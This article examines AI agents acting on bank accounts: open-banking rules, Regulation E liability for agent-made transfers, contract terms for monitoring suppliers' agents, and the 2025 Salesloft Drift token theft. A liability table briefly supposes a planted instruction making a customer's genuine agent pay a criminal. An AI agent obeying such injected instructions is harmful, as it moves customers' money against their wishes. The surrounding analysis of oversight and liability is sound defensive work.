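A bank can also block some outside agents and admit others. Morgan Stanley blocks consumers' agents, but in June it disclosed that it was opening its stock-plan platforms to agents built by corporate clients. It plans to give all 3,400 of those clients access by next year, according to InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*. Corporate clients have contracts with the bank and staff who can answer questions about an agent, while a consumer who gave an app her password usually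 can't explain what it did.

### The unsettled US open-banking rule

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives US consumers the right to electronic information about their financial products. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalised a rule to implement this right in October 2024. The rule would require banks to share data on credit cards and ordinary consumer accounts with companies the customer authorises, including the details needed to start a payment.

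The rule is still in the Code of Federal Regulations, but a federal court in Kentucky has barred the CFPB from enforcing it. Mondaq's *Open Banking Regulation In 2026* says the appeal is on hold while the CFPB rewrites the rule, and that some states are considering their own rules. Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 “Open Banking” Proposal To OIRA For Review* reports that the CFPB has sent its new proposal to the White House for review. The rewrite was still forthcoming on 1 September 2026, when Ward (2026) wrote *What Nonbank Lenders Should Watch In 'Open Banking' Redo*.

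The public argument has mostly been about whether banks may charge for data. Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reports that experts expect either banks or fintechs to sue over the fees, depending on the details. For AI agents, a more important question is who counts as a consumer's representative, which the CFPB has also reopened. If the company behind a personal agent qualifies, a bank will find it harder to refuse it data; otherwise, access will depend on agreements between banks and data providers.

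Even the 2024 version wouldn't give an agent a right to operate an account. It covers access to data and leaves the consequences of any payment to other rules.

### Who bears an unintended transfer

Wurster asked who would be liable if something went wrong. For US consumers' accounts, much of the answer is in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and the rule that implements it, Regulation E. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. A customer who reports a stolen password within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. If she waits longer, she can lose up to $500, and more if she doesn't report unauthorized transfers on her statement within 60 days.

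The definition has an exception for anyone the customer gave the means of access, such as a password. The official commentary applies this exception to a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority the customer gave them. The customer bears the whole loss until she tells the bank that this person is no longer authorized. Regulation E doesn't mention AI agents, so the table shows how the same reasoning would probably apply to them.

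| What happens | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A customer gives an agent her password, and it pays the wrong person | The customer |
| She tells the bank that the agent no longer has authority, and it makes another payment | The bank |
| A criminal tricks her into giving her password to a fake agent | The bank, apart from the customer's limited share |
| A planted instruction makes her genuine agent pay a criminal | Unclear, because the criminal had no authority but she gave the agent its access |

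An industry source told Reuters that transactions "cannot be deemed unauthorized" if the customer shared her credentials. That claim fits the case in the first row but is too broad for the cases in the next two.

In the first row, the Act still requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. If the customer denies sharing her password, the bank's only evidence may be a log of an ordinary login.

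The bank's terms can't reduce the customer's rights under the Act, so breaking a ban on password sharing doesn't by itself make her liable. She may also have a claim against the agent's maker, depending on the maker's terms. The Act doesn't cover business accounts, so a company whose agent pays the wrong supplier has to rely on its contract with the bank and on state commercial law.

IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that Bank of America is developing protocols to determine who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. The bank is also reported to be working with AI providers to make sure that a person approves money leaving an account.

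### Customer choice and the banks' own interests

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that most of the activity in the Axios report involved agents that customers had chosen to act for them, and that this was not a cyberattack. He thinks banks should support such agents, perhaps with read-only access, but he called full access with a customer's password "a different risk category", which is fairly close to the banks' view.

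Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. A customer with $20,000 in cash earning 0.1% would gain about $780 a year by moving it to an account that pays 4%. Few people bother, but an agent could move the money automatically. Schwab earns much of its interest income by investing clients' idle cash, according to The Daily Upside's *Schwab Shows No Wear from AI Agent Disruption in Robust Third quarter*, and its shares fell briefly when Meta launched Muse. Schwab and JPMorgan Chase block outside agents while introducing their own AI tools.

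The security concern still has a basis, because a bank can't inspect an outside agent, and thousands of agents moving deposits on the same day could put a bank under real strain. But security is a more convincing reason to block outside agents if the bank also offers a safe connection that competing agents can use. It is a poor reason to limit customers to the bank's own assistant.

### Contract terms for suppliers' agents

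A bank has more power over a supplier's agent because it can refuse to sign the contract. Suppose the invented bank pays a supplier to run an agent that answers mortgage questions. The bank can log and limit the agent's requests for records, but only the supplier can see what happens to a record after it reaches the supplier's systems. Deloitte notes that banks also often have little insight into a supplier's model updates.

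The table shows the terms that the bank would need for monitoring.

| Term | What the contract requires | What the bank can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on authority | A list of the actions and data the agent may use, and when it must ask a person | Set alerts for anything outside the list |
| Log access | A copy of each tool call, delivered within an hour | Compare the supplier's log with its own |
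| Notice of changes | Warning before a new model, tool or subcontractor | Retest the agent before the change goes live |
| Incident notice | A first report within hours, even if the facts are incomplete | Start its own investigation and meet its reporting deadlines |
| Termination | A right to cut access at once, and the return of data and logs | Stop the agent without losing the evidence |

The law firm Mayer Brown advises banks to treat each agent that a supplier deploys as a separate use case, and to put any increase in the agent's access or autonomy through a formal change process. For higher-risk agents, it suggests a compromise in which the supplier owes compensation only for material breaches of the agent's limits but still reports every action outside them. Those reports help with monitoring because a small breach can be the first sign of a larger problem. These are Mayer Brown's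 views and not OCC requirements.

The contract should also cover the supplier's suppliers. In American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming*, Cliff Goss of Deloitte warns that banks' vendors and other third parties will all use agents. A bank could vet its mortgage supplier carefully and still have customer data pass through an agent the bank doesn't know about.

Federal law requires suppliers to report only some incidents. Under the US banking agencies' 36-hour rule, a supplier must tell the bank about an incident that disrupts, or is reasonably likely to disrupt, its service for four hours or more. The supplier may not have to report a theft of records that doesn't interrupt the service. Regulation S-P requires brokers to make sure that suppliers report a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. A bank has to get a similar commitment through its contract.

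### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, an intruder stole data from hundreds of companies through their connections to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat assistant for company websites. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support messages. The connection used OAuth tokens, so anyone who held a company's token could request data as if they were Drift.

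According to the security firm Mandiant, which investigated the breach, the intruder had access to the GitHub account where Salesloft stored code between March and June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Google's threat-intelligence team said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected and concluded that the intruder was mainly looking for passwords and access keys in the stolen text.

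Most of the companies that publicly confirmed losing data were technology firms, such as Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, so their statements don't show how many banks or insurers lost data. A bank could also have been exposed without using Drift. If it had pasted a password into a support request to Cloudflare, for example, the password could have been in the stolen data.

Cloudflare's account of the theft shows how much a customer can learn from its own logs. The intruder entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August, explored it for several days, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job. Cloudflare learned of the problem only on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it, but it reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

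An alert for unusual volumes or unfamiliar network addresses could have caught the intruder earlier. Google found that the intruder had counted the records in several Salesforce tables, and a chat assistant has little reason to count or export every support case. But an export that takes three minutes will usually finish before anyone reads the alert, so prevention matters more. Okta, which sells login software, reported that the intruder tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses.
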